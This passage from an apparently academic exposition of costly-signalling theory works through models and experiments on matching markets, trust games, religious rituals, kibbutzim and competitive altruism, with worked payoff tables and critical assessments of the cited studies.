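Hoppe and colleagues explain the size of the signals by the harm that agents do to their rivals. When a man joins the market, he pushes every man below him down to the next worse woman. On average, the men's signals add up to these losses, as payments do in some auctions. With three men and three women of types 1, 2 and 3, the top man lowers the other two men's match value by 3 in total, the middle man lowers the bottom man's by 1, and the bottom man lowers nobody's. These losses total 4, or 2/7 of the 14 that the men get from their matches. As the market grows, this fraction rises towards a half.

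Signals are therefore relatively cheaper in small groups, where the next rival down may be far behind. For the uniform population, the formulas of Hoppe and colleagues give these averages per person:

| Number of pairs | From sorted matches | Spent on signals | Left over | Random matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.278 | 0.056 | 0.222 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.318 | 0.136 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
| Very many | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.25 |

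Signalling loses at every size here, but by less in a small group.

In groups of any size, whether signalling leaves people better off than random matching depends on the failure rate, a term from engineering. Here it measures the share of people of type x or better who are only just better than x. The failure rate rises with x in the uniform population, because the people near the top are crowded together, stays constant in the exponential one, and falls in the long-tailed one. If there are as many men as women, random matching gives the higher total when the failure rate rises on both sides, and signalling does when it falls on both sides. If it rises for men and falls for women, the men as a group prefer random matching and the women prefer signalling, so a ban on signalling would help the men but hurt the women.

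For some distributions that fit neither pattern, the better method depends on the size of the group. In one example from Hoppe and colleagues, the share of people below x is x^0.45. Random matching is better in a very large market, but signalling is better when there are two to nine pairs. A formula for infinitely many people may therefore give the wrong answer for foraging bands and villages.

Real signals are often coarser than a full ranking. For example, people either belong to an expensive club or don't, and members meet each other at random. Levy and Razin, in *Preferences over equality in the presence of costly income sorting*, study clubs of this kind among people who differ in income. Suppose a club takes the top half of the uniform population. Its members have an average type of 0.75 and everyone else averages 0.25, so the person at the cutoff of 0.5 is willing to pay up to 0.25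 to get in. If that is the fee, the average payoff after fees is 0.1875, which is more than the 0.167 under a full ranking but less than the 0.25 with no club.

The club's weaker members would be better off if it didn't exist. Someone of type 0.6 keeps 0.2 inside the club and would get 0.15 outside it, but would get 0.3 if there were no club. Levy and Razin find that clubs lower the average payoff, however many there are and wherever the cutoffs lie, if the people above any cutoff exceed it on average by less than the population's average type. The uniform population meets this condition. In the exponential population the two amounts are always equal, so every system of clubs gives the same average payoff as having none.

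### When the cost is somebody's income

These calculations treat the cost of the signal as pure waste. If the cost is instead a fee paid to someone, the agents' choices stay the same. In the uniform population, a matchmaker who charged x²/2 would collect 0.167 per person, while better matches would add only 0.083. Participants would be worse off by the difference, but they and the matchmaker together would have 0.333 per person instead of 0.25.

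Sharing the fees out equally changes whether sorting leaves each person better off. Everyone gets back 0.167 regardless of what they spent, so the refund doesn't weaken the incentive to signal honestly.

| Type | Random matching | Signals wasted | Fees shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.292 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 |

Every type gains in the last column, though the middle types gain least. The signals and matches are the same as in the previous column.

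Hoppe and colleagues point out that paying the fee to one's partner doesn't reduce the waste if the partner's side is signalling too. Suppose that men signal by paying the women they match with, as in a bride price. A woman of type 0.8 gets 0.64 from the match and another 0.32 from the man. Women now compete for the payments as well as for the men, so she spends 0.64 on her own signal instead of 0.32. The man's 0.32 is no longer wasted, but she wastes 0.32 more. If women's types were visible, she would not need to signal and could keep the money.

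How the waste is divided also depends on how much types vary on each side. Suppose women's types are uniformly distributed and each man's type is the square of his partner's. The men at the top then differ from one another more than the women do, so a woman loses more by dropping a rank, and women spend twice as much on signals as men. Hoppe and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why dowries grew in some societies when new kinds of work made men's prospects more unequal.

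Governments have tried to limit such spending. The English Parliament regulated dress in the fourteenth century, and India prohibited dowries in 1961. By the results above, a ban benefits nearly everyone when people are fairly alike, but leaves people worse off on average when a few are far better partners than the rest.

A signal that helps other people is better than a fee, because they can gain more from the help than the sender gives up, as in the 2001 model. But the benefit has to go to people who can't return it to the sender. Otherwise cheats can recover what they gave up, as they did with useful gifts in Carmichael and MacLeod's model.

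### When trustworthy partners are rare

Hoppe and colleagues' agents produce more when good types pair with good types. Players in the b and k game don't, because a cooperator gives b and bears k whoever its partner is. If a share x always cooperates, the average payoff is 2x under both perfect sorting and random matching. Sorting only moves the benefits of cooperation from defectors to cooperators, so a wasteful signal lowers the average payoff by its cost. Sorting can raise the average only by changing what people do or which types are left later on.

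Trust is the clearest case in which signalling changes what people do. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2021), in *Parochial cooperation and the emergence of signalling norms*, argue that tattoos, piercings and other painful customs arise when groups compete and people need to know who is a friend. They see following such a custom as a commitment to cooperate within the group rather than a display of quality. According to Holdahl and Wu, the trustees in their model are either patient or impatient, and signalling makes people collectively better off only if patient trustees are rare enough.

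An earlier version with explicit payoffs shows why. In the experiments that Przepiorka and Diekmann, in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, ran on this game, a truster and a trustee each get P = 5 if there is no trust. If the trustee repays trust, each gets R = 10. If the trustee cheats, it gets T = 20 and the truster gets S = −10. An impatient trustee plays once. A patient one plays three rounds on average, as long as it repays, so trust is worth 30 to it in total. Let δ be the chance of another round with a patient trustee, here two thirds. A signal that costs c separates the two kinds if

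R/(1 − δ) − P > c > T − P,

which here means that c is between 15 and 25. Patient trustees gain 25 by being trusted and impatient ones only 15.

Without a signal, trusters compare the expected payoff from trusting, 30α − 10(1 − α), with the 5 they get from not trusting, where α is the share of patient trustees. They trust everyone if α is above 0.375 and nobody if it is below. The next table gives the average payoffs for a signal that costs 16.

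| Share of patient trustees | Signal | Truster | Trustee | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | none, so no trust | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 25% | sent by patient trustees | 11.25 | 7.25 | 18.5 |
| 50% | none, so everyone is trusted | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| 50% | sent by patient trustees | 17.5 | 9.5 | 27 |

When a quarter of trustees are patient, the signal creates trust that would not otherwise exist, and both sides gain. When half are patient, trust would exist without the signal. The signal then protects trusters from cheats, but the trusters gain only what the cheats lose, so the cost of the signal is a net loss.

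Przepiorka and Diekmann's claim that signalling always lowers the joint payoff above the threshold is too strong. It is true with their payoffs because a cheat and its victim together get 20 − 10 = 10, the same as two people who never trusted each other. If cheating destroys more than it transfers, preventing it can be worth the signal. If a cheated truster got −100 instead of −10, for example, the threshold would rise to about 0.81. With 82 per cent patient trustees, a pair's joint payoff would then average 34.8 without the signal and 37.9 with it. The claim therefore holds for swindles but may fail when a partner's betrayal could get someone killed.

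Signalling did worse in experiments than in theory. In Oxford, 172 people played the game in which either a quarter or half of the trustees were patient, and trustees could buy the truster a card for between 0 and 20. Patient trustees spent more on cards, and trusters trusted those who spent more. But the chance to buy cards didn't raise overall trust when patient trustees were rare, and it lowered trust when they were common. Trusters earned slightly more with the cards, by 0.53 and 1.23, but trustees lost 3.20 and 6.15, so the joint payoff fell in both conditions. Three further experiments in Switzerland and Russia, all with few patient trustees, also found no rise in trust.

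Przepiorka and Diekmann explain the result by pointing out that between 33 and 41 per cent of the impatient trustees repaid trust although they gained nothing by it. Trusters seem to have expected this, since about a third of them trusted even without cards, when the theory predicted that none would. Once cards were available, a cheap card or none became a reason for suspicion. The explanation fits the theory well, perhaps a little too conveniently, because it means that the experiment never created the distrust that signalling should help to overcome.

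### Minorities and majorities

The same threshold affects which groups adopt a signal. Macanovic, Tsvetkova and colleagues (2024), in *Signals of belonging*, simulate the trust game with two groups in conflict. Trustees repay members of their own group and cheat outsiders. They can display a mark of membership that outsiders can't fake or recognise, and trusters can make their trust depend on it. Agents copy the more successful members of their own group.

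Each player gets 20 if there is no trust. If there is trust, two members of the same group get 40 each, while a cheat gets 35 and its victim gets 5. Without marks, trusting everyone is worthwhile only if at least 43 per cent of the people one meets are from one's own group, so a member of a group that makes up a fifth of the population trusts nobody. If its group uses marks, a trustee gains 20 in the one meeting in five with its own group, or 4 on average, so it will accept any mark that costs up to 4.

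In a majority group, trusters already do well by trusting everyone. If the majority makes up 60 per cent of the population, its trusters switch to trusting only people with marks once half of their fellow members display one. Trusters in a minority, however, lose nothing by looking for marks even when hardly anyone has them. This fits the finding of Macanovic and colleagues that costly marks that first appear by chance spread mainly in minorities. Free marks spread in groups of any size, sometimes at the expense of the minority. This may be partly because minority trustees can earn 35 by cheating a majority that trusts everyone, and they lose this income when the majority starts to look for marks.

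### Populations that grow and fight

Holdahl and Wu study how signalling affects a population over many generations, with customs like Polynesian tattooing in mind. The tattooing was extremely painful, could cause fatal infections and sometimes took more than a year to heal. They compare two populations that start out identical, with 20 per cent high types. In one, high types give up K = 0.1 in payoff to find each other, and in the other, everyone pairs at random. The payoffs are the reproduction rates given earlier.

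In the signalling population, high types multiply by 1.05 in every generation and low types by 0.80. In the other population, each type's growth factor depends on the mix of types. The factor for high types there starts at 0.95, because most of their partners are low types, and approaches 1.15 as low types disappear. Holdahl and Wu's equations give the following results when each population starts at a size of 1.

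| Generation | Size with signalling | Size without | High types with signalling | High types without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 49% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 79% | 63% |
| 15 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 94% | 86% |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 98% | 96% |
| 25 | 0.68 | 0.98 | nearly all | 99% |

Both populations shrink at first because low types don't replace themselves. From about generation 10, high types multiply faster without the signal than with it, and at about generation 21 the population without signalling becomes larger. From then on, signalling still slows reproduction, though there are almost no low types left to avoid.

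If a share h of the population are high types, sorting raises average reproduction by 0.2h(1 − h), and the signal lowers it by 0.1h. Sorting by the signal therefore leaves the average member better off only if h is below one half. As in the trust game, a costly signal benefits the group when good partners are scarce.

Without a war, the signalling population falls permanently behind the other population. Holdahl and Wu also find that signallers lose when both kinds of high type live in a single population, since those who don't signal take over once low types are rare. Signalling survives only if the two populations go to war, in which case each member of either population kills β members of the other per generation from generation T on. If the war starts after the other population has become larger, the signallers always lose. If it starts earlier, they win only if β is high enough for the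 war to end before their slower growth matters. For example, according to the equations, the signallers win a war that starts at generation 15 if β = 0.1 but lose it if β = 0.02.

A less costly signal or a lower initial share of high types also helps the signallers. Holdahl and Wu suggest that a fast-changing environment would favour signalling, since each change makes a new trait useful and those who have it are rare at first. All of this comes from simulations of a simple kind of war in which the two populations never trade, intermarry or copy each other's customs. A losing tribe that could give up tattooing would be able to avoid its cost.

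The timing is reversed when the type at stake is cooperation, because cooperators don't take over on their own. Take the signal from the b and k game that cost cooperators 1.5 and defectors 3.2, and suppose half the population are cooperators who always cooperate. With random matching, the average payoff starts at 1 and falls to 0 as defectors take over. With the signal, it starts at only 0.25 but rises to 0.5 as defectors die out. The signal therefore leaves the first generations worse off, and cooperators in later generations must keep sending it because defectors could return as soon as they stopped.

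## Do costly entry rules bring cooperative people together in groups?

For centuries, some groups have made costly demands of their members, such as wearing unusual clothes, giving up ordinary foods or praying for hours each day. If such rules keep defectors out, members should be more cooperative than other people. But belonging to the group may also make members more cooperative, and most of the evidence does not clearly distinguish the two effects.

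### Sacrifice and stigma

In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, Iannaccone (1992) treats religion as a club good, which members produce together and enjoy more when others take part. A service is better in a full church with loud singing, but someone who stays silent and gives nothing enjoys it too. Iannaccone argues that perfectly rational members who don't enjoy suffering can still gain from rules that waste their resources or bar them from outside pursuits. The rules deter people who want the benefits but care little for the group. They also make life outside the group less rewarding, so those who stay contribute more to the group.

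Suppose four group members have 10 tokens each. A token is worth 1 to a member who keeps it, while a token given to the group is worth 0.4 to each of the four. Members get 10 each if they all keep everything and 16 each if they all give everything. Someone who keeps everything while the others give everything gets 22. Now suppose a rule lowers the value of a kept token to 0.55. Members who all give everything still get 16, because they keep no tokens, but someone who keeps everything while the others give gets only 17.5. Giving a token used to lower the giver's payoff by 0.6 and now lowers it by 0.15, so even a mild wish to contribute may be enough to make someone give.

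Unlike a flat fee, this kind of sacrifice takes more from cheats than from cooperators. In the b and k game, that difference had to exceed the cost of cooperating. Here the rule takes 4.5 from a free rider and nothing from a full contributor, but giving all 10 tokens costs 6, so a selfish member still does better by keeping them. A selfish member would do better by giving only if the rule cut the value of a kept token below 0.4.

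Ruffle and Sosis (2003), in *Does It Pay To Pray?*, report that Iannaccone tested the theory with American survey data from 1986 to 1990. After controlling for demographic differences, he found that members of stricter churches attended more often, gave more and prayed more. This fits the theory, but devout people may simply like strict churches.

The theory also implies that a government subsidy can make a group stricter. If the subsidy makes membership more valuable, it attracts more free riders, and the group has to demand more to keep them out. Ruffle and Sosis cite work by Berman (2000), who argues that Israeli subsidies to ultra-Orthodox Jews had this effect. Ultra-Orthodox men in Israel stayed in religious study, and out of paid work, until the age of 40 on average, much longer than those in other countries.

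### Rituals and the fear of punishment

In Iannaccone's model, members share a club good. Levy and Razin (2009), in *Religious Organizations*, a working paper that led to a 2012 article, instead study how religion affects dealings between two people. Random pairs play a prisoner's dilemma once, and then each player has good or bad luck. Secular people think their luck doesn't depend on how they played. Religious people may believe that defecting makes bad luck more likely, through divine punishment or karma. The strength of this belief is each person's hidden type. Joining the religion activates the belief and requires a publicly visible ritual that costs r.

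For a religious person, the belief that defecting makes bad luck more likely works like a reward m for cooperating. If good luck is worth 4 and bad luck −4, and the person thinks defecting raises the chance of bad luck by 25 percentage points, then m is 2. Unlike the reward for mutual cooperation discussed earlier, m doesn't depend on what the partner does.

Levy and Razin assume that cooperating is a smaller sacrifice when the partner also cooperates, so T − R is less than P − S. This is the earlier test R + P > T + S in another form. For example, let R = 4, T = 5, P = 2 and S = 0. Cooperating then costs 1 against a cooperator and 2 against a defector. Religious people with m below 1 always defect, those with m between 1 and 2 are conditional cooperators, and those with m above 2 cooperate with anybody. If m is spread evenly between 0 and 8, Levy and Razin's conditions give these results:

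| Cost of the ritual, r | Who joins | How members behave |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.32 | everyone | six in seven cooperate with each other |
| 0.32 to 0.375 | all but some of those who always defect | most cooperate with each other, a few defect |
| 0.375 to 0.75 | 88% to 75% of people | all cooperate with each other, some defect against outsiders |
| Above 0.75 | fewer than 75% | all cooperate with everyone |

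The ritual changes how partners treat people, because conditional cooperators cooperate with those who have performed it and defect against the rest. It doesn't change whom people meet, so the index of assortativity is zero. The ritual's cost, r, must be positive if anyone is to stay secular. If it were free, people who planned to defect against everyone would perform it too, since they would then get 5 instead of 2 from meeting a conditional cooperator.

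In the table, stricter religions are smaller and their members cooperate more. Levy and Razin prove that this holds when luck matters enough. The result is about selection, but the model also assumes that ritual changes people, since even someone with a large m defects until they join.

Levy and Razin also show that a religion can leave everyone materially better off than they would be in a wholly secular society. In the example, everyone would earn 2 without the religion. If the ritual costs about 0.59, 81 per cent of people join. After subtracting the ritual's cost, members who cooperate with everyone earn 2.7 and conditional cooperators earn 3.0. But outsiders earn 4.25, because most people they meet cooperate with them and they never cooperate in return. Members are content because of the rewards they expect, but the survival condition fails. If people copied those with the highest material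 payoffs, the religion would shrink. Levy and Razin don't model such copying, though they let people revise their beliefs after good or bad luck.

Costly entry rules might help even if everyone is the same type. Gagnon (2014), in *With God We Trust*, models people who get angry when someone they trusted cheats them, and who will pay to punish the cheat. The more they trusted, the angrier they get. Such people may all cooperate for fear of punishment, or they may not trust each other at all, which leaves defectors with little to fear. If a group's requirements are costly enough, nobody who planned to defect would join, so members can expect cooperation from one another. The cost coordinates their expectations, and it screens people out only if some would never cooperate.

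### Rituals or a record of conduct

A group could also judge people by their past behaviour. Levy and Razin, in *Rituals or Good Works*, compare this method with costly rituals. In the ritual-based religion, people decide whether to perform a costly ritual and then play once. In the discipline-based religion, they play twice with different partners, and the second partner knows how they behaved the first time. Everyone feels some reward for cooperating, but its size varies from person to person.

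In one of their examples, R = 3, T = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, and the felt reward is spread evenly between 0 and 2. The half of the population with a reward above 1 would cooperate with a partner who was sure to cooperate. A ritual that costs 1 picks out exactly these people. Past conduct identifies them less well, because people with rewards between 1 and 1.5 cooperate the first time and then defect against partners who trust them.

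| | Ritual | Past conduct, first game | Past conduct, second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 25% | 25% | 6% |
| Only one cooperates | 0% | 50% | 13% |
| Both defect | 75% | 25% | 81% |
| Average material payoff | 1.75 | 2.25 | 2.06 |

(Levy and Razin report 72 per cent mutual defection in the second game, but with that figure the percentages don't add up to 100.) The ritual is the more accurate signal and produces more mutual cooperation, but its cost outweighs the gain. Cooperating to earn a good reputation at least benefits the first partner.

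The ritual religion in this example does worse than universal defection, which would give everyone 2. It has the same problem as any signal that costs everyone the same in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

Ritual can still be better than discipline. With R = 3.9, T = 4 and P = 3.7, Levy and Razin find an average payoff of about 3.6 with rituals and 3.4 with discipline. Accurate signals are worth more in this case because a pair in which only one partner cooperates gets 4 in total, while a pair of defectors gets 7.4. But people would again earn more, 3.7, if nobody cooperated.

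Levy and Razin apply the model to sixteenth-century Geneva. Calvin kept only two of the Catholic Church's seven sacraments and set up the Consistory, which monitored people's behaviour and publicly scolded offenders. Several Swiss cities chose between the old and new churches by a council vote. In the model, people with weak beliefs favour discipline because they benefit from others' good behaviour, and any group that supports ritual must include people with intermediate beliefs. The history fits the model, although Levy and Razin acknowledge that many other political and economic forces were at work.

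### Choosing a wasteful group in the laboratory

Real religions combine rules with doctrine, friendship and upbringing, so it's hard to know what the rules do by themselves. Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013), in *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs*, removed these other influences. They ran the four-person token game described above with 120 students at George Mason University, plus 40 in control sessions. Before some rounds, each student chose how much a kept token should be worth in their group, from 0.95 down to 0.55. The experimenters grouped students with similar choices and set the value of a kept token in each group to the average of its members' choices.

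A 2010 draft of the paper reports how many of their 10 tokens students gave on average:

| Round | Groups that chose a sacrifice | Groups that kept 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| First sacrifice round, after a normal game | 3.75 | 1.34 |
| First sacrifice round, no earlier game | 4.89 | 2.50 |
| Second sacrifice round | 4.75 | 1.40 |

The students also said how much they would give for each possible average gift by the rest of their group. Those who would give almost nothing whatever the others did counted as free riders. Only about 16 per cent of free riders chose a sacrifice, compared with 42 to 59 per cent of the other types. This is good evidence of selection, though the classification uses answers from the sacrifice rounds, where a lower return on kept tokens may have made some students more generous. But about 26 per cent of students counted as free riders in both the normal and the sacrifice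 rounds, so this probably had little effect on the classification.

Aimone and colleagues think that the rule also had a direct effect, because giving costs less when kept tokens are worth less. Total earnings rose slightly with the size of the sacrifice, clearly in the second sacrifice round but only marginally in the first. A free rider could have taken advantage of this, since even the strictest group would have cost them only 4 more than the mildest. In the second round, the average gap in gifts between the two kinds of group was worth about the same amount to someone who gave nothing. Caution, or doubt that anyone would be generous, may therefore have kept free riders out as much as the cost did.

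Because the students had no common doctrine or identity, Aimone and colleagues suggest that shared sacrifice could help any group, including military units, sports clubs and prison gangs. The experiment shows that sacrifice can work without religion, but not that those groups hold together because of it.

Lang, Chvaja and colleagues (2022), in *Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action*, tested a signal that everyone in the group had to pay for, however much they gave. They first asked 372 Czech students how much they would give to a common pool for each amount that others might give. They used the answers to classify 171 students as cooperators, 107 as tempted to free-ride when others gave a lot, and 94 as selfish. The students then chose between a group whose members threw away part of their money before every round, to show that they intended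 to contribute, and a group without this requirement. The members who signalled threw away 15 per cent of their money in the high-cost condition and 2.5 per cent in the low-cost condition.

About a week later, 284 of them played five rounds in groups of four. Each player received 40 crowns per round, and the experimenters doubled the common pool and divided it equally. The earnings in the table are Lang and colleagues' estimates, and the average contributions are calculated from those earnings.

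| | High cost, signal | High cost, no signal | Low cost, signal | Low cost, no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who chose the group | 90 | 99 | 122 | 61 |
| Cooperators' chance of choosing it | 57% | 43% | 67% | 33% |
| Selfish students' chance of choosing it | 32% | 68% | 61% | 39% |
| Chance of contributing nothing in a round | 6% | 25% | 8% | 16% |
| Average share of remaining money contributed | 68% | 44% | 61% | 42% |
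| Earnings over five rounds, in crowns | 286 | 287 | 313 | 284 |

The high-cost signal sorted people better than the low-cost one, though the difference was uncertain. Even so, 43 per cent of cooperators avoided the high-cost signal and a third of selfish students sent it. Lang and colleagues had expected the high-cost signallers to earn the most, but the extra contributions only made up for the money they had thrown away. The low-cost signallers earned about 10 per cent more than everybody else.

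Selection by type can't explain all of this. If the mix of types was the same in both conditions, cooperators made up about 55 per cent of the high-cost signallers and 38 per cent of those who avoided that signal. In the low-cost condition, they made up about 46 per cent of signallers and 45 per cent of non-signallers, so the signal hardly sorted people by type. Yet the low-cost signallers still contributed much more than the non-signallers. Throwing away even one crown may have led members to expect more from one another, as in Gagnon's model. It's also possible that optimistic people chose the signal, and that the earlier test didn't measure optimism.

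Lang and colleagues point out that real groups usually hold their harshest rituals rarely, for example at initiations. If the high-cost signallers had thrown away 6 crowns once instead of five times and contributed at the same rate, they would have earned about 326 crowns, more than any other group. But a single payment might also have deterred fewer selfish students. Expensive signals may make more sense when one traitor can ruin the whole group's effort. Lang and colleagues cite a survey of 60 small-scale societies, in which the societies that went to war more often had costlier rituals.

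### Communes and kibbutzim

Communes depend on cooperation to survive because their members share income and property. In work that Ruffle and Sosis summarise, Sosis (2000) found that religious communes in the nineteenth-century United States were two to four times as likely as secular ones to survive any given year. Sosis and Bressler (2003) then recorded what such communes required of their members and what they forbade. Costlier rules were associated with greater success, but only among religious communes.

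If costly rules worked only by screening, they should have helped secular communes too. Sosis and Bressler suggest that religious beliefs are harder to disprove than secular ones, so the commitment they support lasts longer. If so, belief itself affected behaviour, and costly rules played a supporting part. The data can't settle the matter, because nobody assigned rules to communes at random. Founders with unusually committed followers could have asked more of them, and their communes might have lasted without the strict rules.

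Ruffle and Sosis had better data on individuals. They studied 558 members of 18 Israeli kibbutzim, which are communal settlements where members traditionally earn equal incomes. Seven of the kibbutzim were religious, and the other 11 were secular and of similar size, age, wealth and degree of privatisation. Members played a game in their homes with an anonymous member of the same kibbutz. Each player could ask for any amount from an envelope of 100 shekels. If they asked for more than 100 in total, both got nothing. Otherwise, each got what they asked for, and the experimenters increased the remainder by half and split it equally between them. Two players who asked for nothing would get 75 each, but if one asked for nothing, the other would do best by asking for all 100.

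| Members | Average amount taken, in shekels |
|---|---|
| Religious men | 29.9 |
| Religious men who attend synagogue daily | 27.2 |
| Religious men who attend less often | 33.1 |
| Religious women | 33.7 |
| Secular men | 30.1 |
| Secular women | 30.5 |

The religious members practise Modern Orthodox Judaism, which obliges men but not women to pray in public three times a day. Men who prayed in public daily took the least, while women's attendance was unrelated to how much they took. This suggests that attendance is informative only where the community expects it. Ruffle and Sosis cite a similar result from an experiment by Orbell and colleagues (1992), in which churchgoing was associated with cooperation among Mormons in a largely Mormon town in Utah, but not among non-Mormons there or in a less religious part of Oregon.

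Ruffle and Sosis conclude that religious men are the most cooperative of the four groups, but the simple averages don't support this. Religious men took almost exactly as much as secular men, and religious members as a whole took slightly more than secular ones. The gap of about 11 shekels between religious and secular men appears only after controlling for variables such as how much a player expected the partner to take. Some of these variables, such as the number of meals eaten in the communal dining hall, were associated with lower claims only on secular kibbutzim. The difference between men who attend daily and other religious men is firmer evidence because it doesn't require comparing two kinds of community.

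Secular members also had costly commitments. Those who worked outside the kibbutz, often as professionals who handed over high salaries, could have been richer if they had left. They took about 6 shekels less than other members.

None of this shows that prayer makes people cooperative. The longer members had lived on a religious kibbutz, the more they took, except for men who attended prayers daily. Ruffle and Sosis suggest that ritual may counteract a gradual loss of idealism. But men who lose their idealism may stop attending, which would produce the same pattern. Ruffle and Sosis accept that self-selection could explain the results, and the version published in 2007 leaves both possibilities open. The game was also anonymous, so it tested whether regular worshippers are more cooperative but not whether anyone benefits from finding them.

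### Copying instead of screening

Brusse and colleagues compare signalling with a rival explanation that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2009. Henrich calls costly acts of this kind credibility-enhancing displays. People learn beliefs from others, and they trust those who act on the beliefs they profess. Someone who says that blue mushrooms are safe is more convincing after eating one. Similarly, a worshipper who gives money away seems to really believe in a heavenly reward. Observers adopt the belief, come to see the sacrifice as worthwhile, and then make it themselves.

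Henrich's model has two stable states, one where nobody holds the belief or performs the act and one where everybody does both. Once enough people have adopted both, the rest follow, even if the act leaves them worse off. The model explains how the belief itself spreads, and unlike a signal, the act doesn't have to bring better treatment from anyone.

He made two objections to the signalling account of religion. The first was that a ritual doesn't cost a non-believer more money or health than a believer, so it shouldn't separate them. The second was that he knew of no model in which signals solve a prisoner's dilemma among more than two people. Brusse and colleagues reply to the first that signals can separate types when the types benefit differently from sending them, or when only cheats would incur the costs. For example, a gang tattoo does a loyal member little harm but could get a deserter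 killed. They reply to the second that models of signalling in larger groups exist, as do related models in which helping earns a reputation that others reward.

The reply to the first objection is right about signalling in general, but Henrich still has a point about cooperation. Unless a ritual, like the tattoo, costs defectors far more than cooperators, cooperators who perform it need lasting relationships or some other source of material gain to do as well as defectors.

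The two accounts are compatible, since the same sacrifice can both impress possible partners and persuade observers to adopt the belief behind it. But signalling predicts that people who perform costly acts will be more cooperative, as the men who prayed daily were. Henrich's theory predicts this only if we also assume that the copied belief encourages cooperation, as belief in a god who punishes cheats might. It also explains little about the Czech experiment, where the students had no belief to copy.

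Other evidence fits Henrich's theory better. In one study that Brusse and colleagues review, parents' costly religious acts predicted their children's faith better than the parents' stated beliefs did. In another, at a Hindu festival in Mauritius where worshippers pierce their bodies, those who found the ritual more painful gave more money afterwards, whether they took part or only watched. If the ritual were a signal that committed people find easier to send, the most generous participants should perhaps have reported less pain. They note, however, that signalling theory's main prediction is about people who stayed away, and the study didn't test how painful the ritual would have been for them. Brusse and colleagues found almost no research that measured both a costly act's link with cooperation and its power to spread a belief.

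## Do people choose partners by their costly acts?

Entry rules apply to whole groups, but people also give money away, share food and punish cheats on their own initiative. If these acts are signals, four predictions follow. People should do more of them when observers can choose partners. Observers should prefer partners who do more of them. Those people should turn out to be better partners. And the acts should cost reliable people less than they cost unreliable ones, or benefit them more.

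### Competitive altruism

The biologist Gilbert Roberts described the process in 1998 and called it competitive altruism, by analogy with reciprocal altruism, which means helping someone who will later help in return. People first help others in public, then choose partners, and the most generous choose each other. They judge potential partners by how much they give compared with everyone else, so each person has a reason to give a little more than the next. This resembles the matching by rank in Hoppe and colleagues' model, except that some of the spending benefits other people.

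*The benefits of being seen to help others* (Roberts, Raihani and colleagues, 2021) compares this process with indirect reciprocity, the best-known theory of why a good reputation is beneficial. In indirect reciprocity, A helps B at a cost of k, and C, who saw or heard about it, later helps A at the same cost. If being helped brings a benefit of b = 3 and k = 1, A gains on average when observers reward helping more than one time in three.

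In image scoring, the simplest form of indirect reciprocity, a person's score rises when they help and falls when they refuse. Refusing to help a known cheat also lowers the score, so everyone has a reason to help cheats, and cooperation can collapse. Rules that excuse such refusals solve the problem, but observers then have to know whom each person refused and why. Roberts and colleagues find mixed evidence that people make this distinction. Partner choice avoids the problem because an observer benefits from picking a generous partner.

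| | Indirect reciprocity | Partner choice |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer does | gives something up to reward the helper | picks the helper, for the observer's own benefit |
| What the observer cares about | what the helper has done | what the helper is likely to do next |
| Must the help benefit anyone? | yes | no |
| Do people compete to give more? | no | yes |

Charity shows how partner choice differs from indirect reciprocity. Indirect reciprocity works only if people help those who help others, and a donor to famine relief can't check how generous the recipients have been. Partner choice requires only that the gift reveal something about the giver. The theory explains less about what happens after the choice. Roberts and colleagues leave open whether reciprocity, shared interests or something else makes the partners cooperate, and none of these would be present between strangers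 in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They also want evidence for the survival condition, that givers end up with higher net payoffs.

### Do people give more when others can choose?

Barclay and Willer (2007), in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*, let pairs of adults give away up to $10 each and doubled whatever they gave. A third person then played the game with one of the two. This person either knew nothing about the earlier gifts and was paired at random, knew about the gifts but was still paired at random, or knew about them and chose a partner. People gave most when the third person could choose, and the most generous people were chosen more often. Observers were also more sceptical of generosity when a dishonest giver had more to gain from it, as expected if a signal must cost more when the reward is larger.

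*Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun, 2024) describes a similar experiment with children. Eight-year-olds shared more when they knew that someone might pick them for a later game, but five-year-olds did not. *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* (2021) reports on players who learned about one another through gossip. Their cooperation also rose when they could be selected as partners, and cooperators sent more honest gossip than defectors.

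The best attempt to repeat Barclay and Willer's result failed. Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani recruited 2,253 people online for *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (2022). One player divided 50 cents with a stranger, either equally or 45 to 5. A third party with another 50 cents decided how much of it to spend if the division was unfair. For each cent spent, some third parties could take a cent from the unfair player, and others could give a cent to the victim. One of each pair of third parties then played a trust game with a bystander, who could send them up to 30 cents. The experimenters tripled whatever the bystander sent, and the third party decided how much to return. As before, the bystander either didn't know what the third parties had done, knew, or knew and could choose between them.

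Third parties spent about 5 cents more when the bystander would know, and 8 cents more when the bystander could also choose. The 3-cent difference could be due to chance. So people cared about being seen, but there is little sign that they competed to be picked.

Batistoni and colleagues suggest that the reward for being chosen was too uncertain. Barclay and Willer's chosen players received fresh money, whereas a bystander in the later experiment might send nothing. On average, though, bystanders sent 18 cents, which was tripled to 54, and third parties kept 36 after returning a third. Someone who returned half would still have kept 27. When two helpers had spent different amounts, bystanders chose the one who had spent more 63 times out of 65. Outspending a rival was therefore worth roughly 25 to 34 cents, while the average helper spent 16. Competing would have been profitable, but many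 people seem not to have foreseen how strongly bystanders would prefer the more generous helper. About a third of the third parties misunderstood some of the incentives, but excluding them barely changed the results.

Some evidence of competition comes from outside the laboratory. On fundraising websites, men responded to other men's large donations to attractive women by making large donations themselves. Roberts and colleagues count this as competitive helping. But the woman herself benefits from the donations, so the men may only be competing for her attention, and their gifts need not reveal anything about their character.

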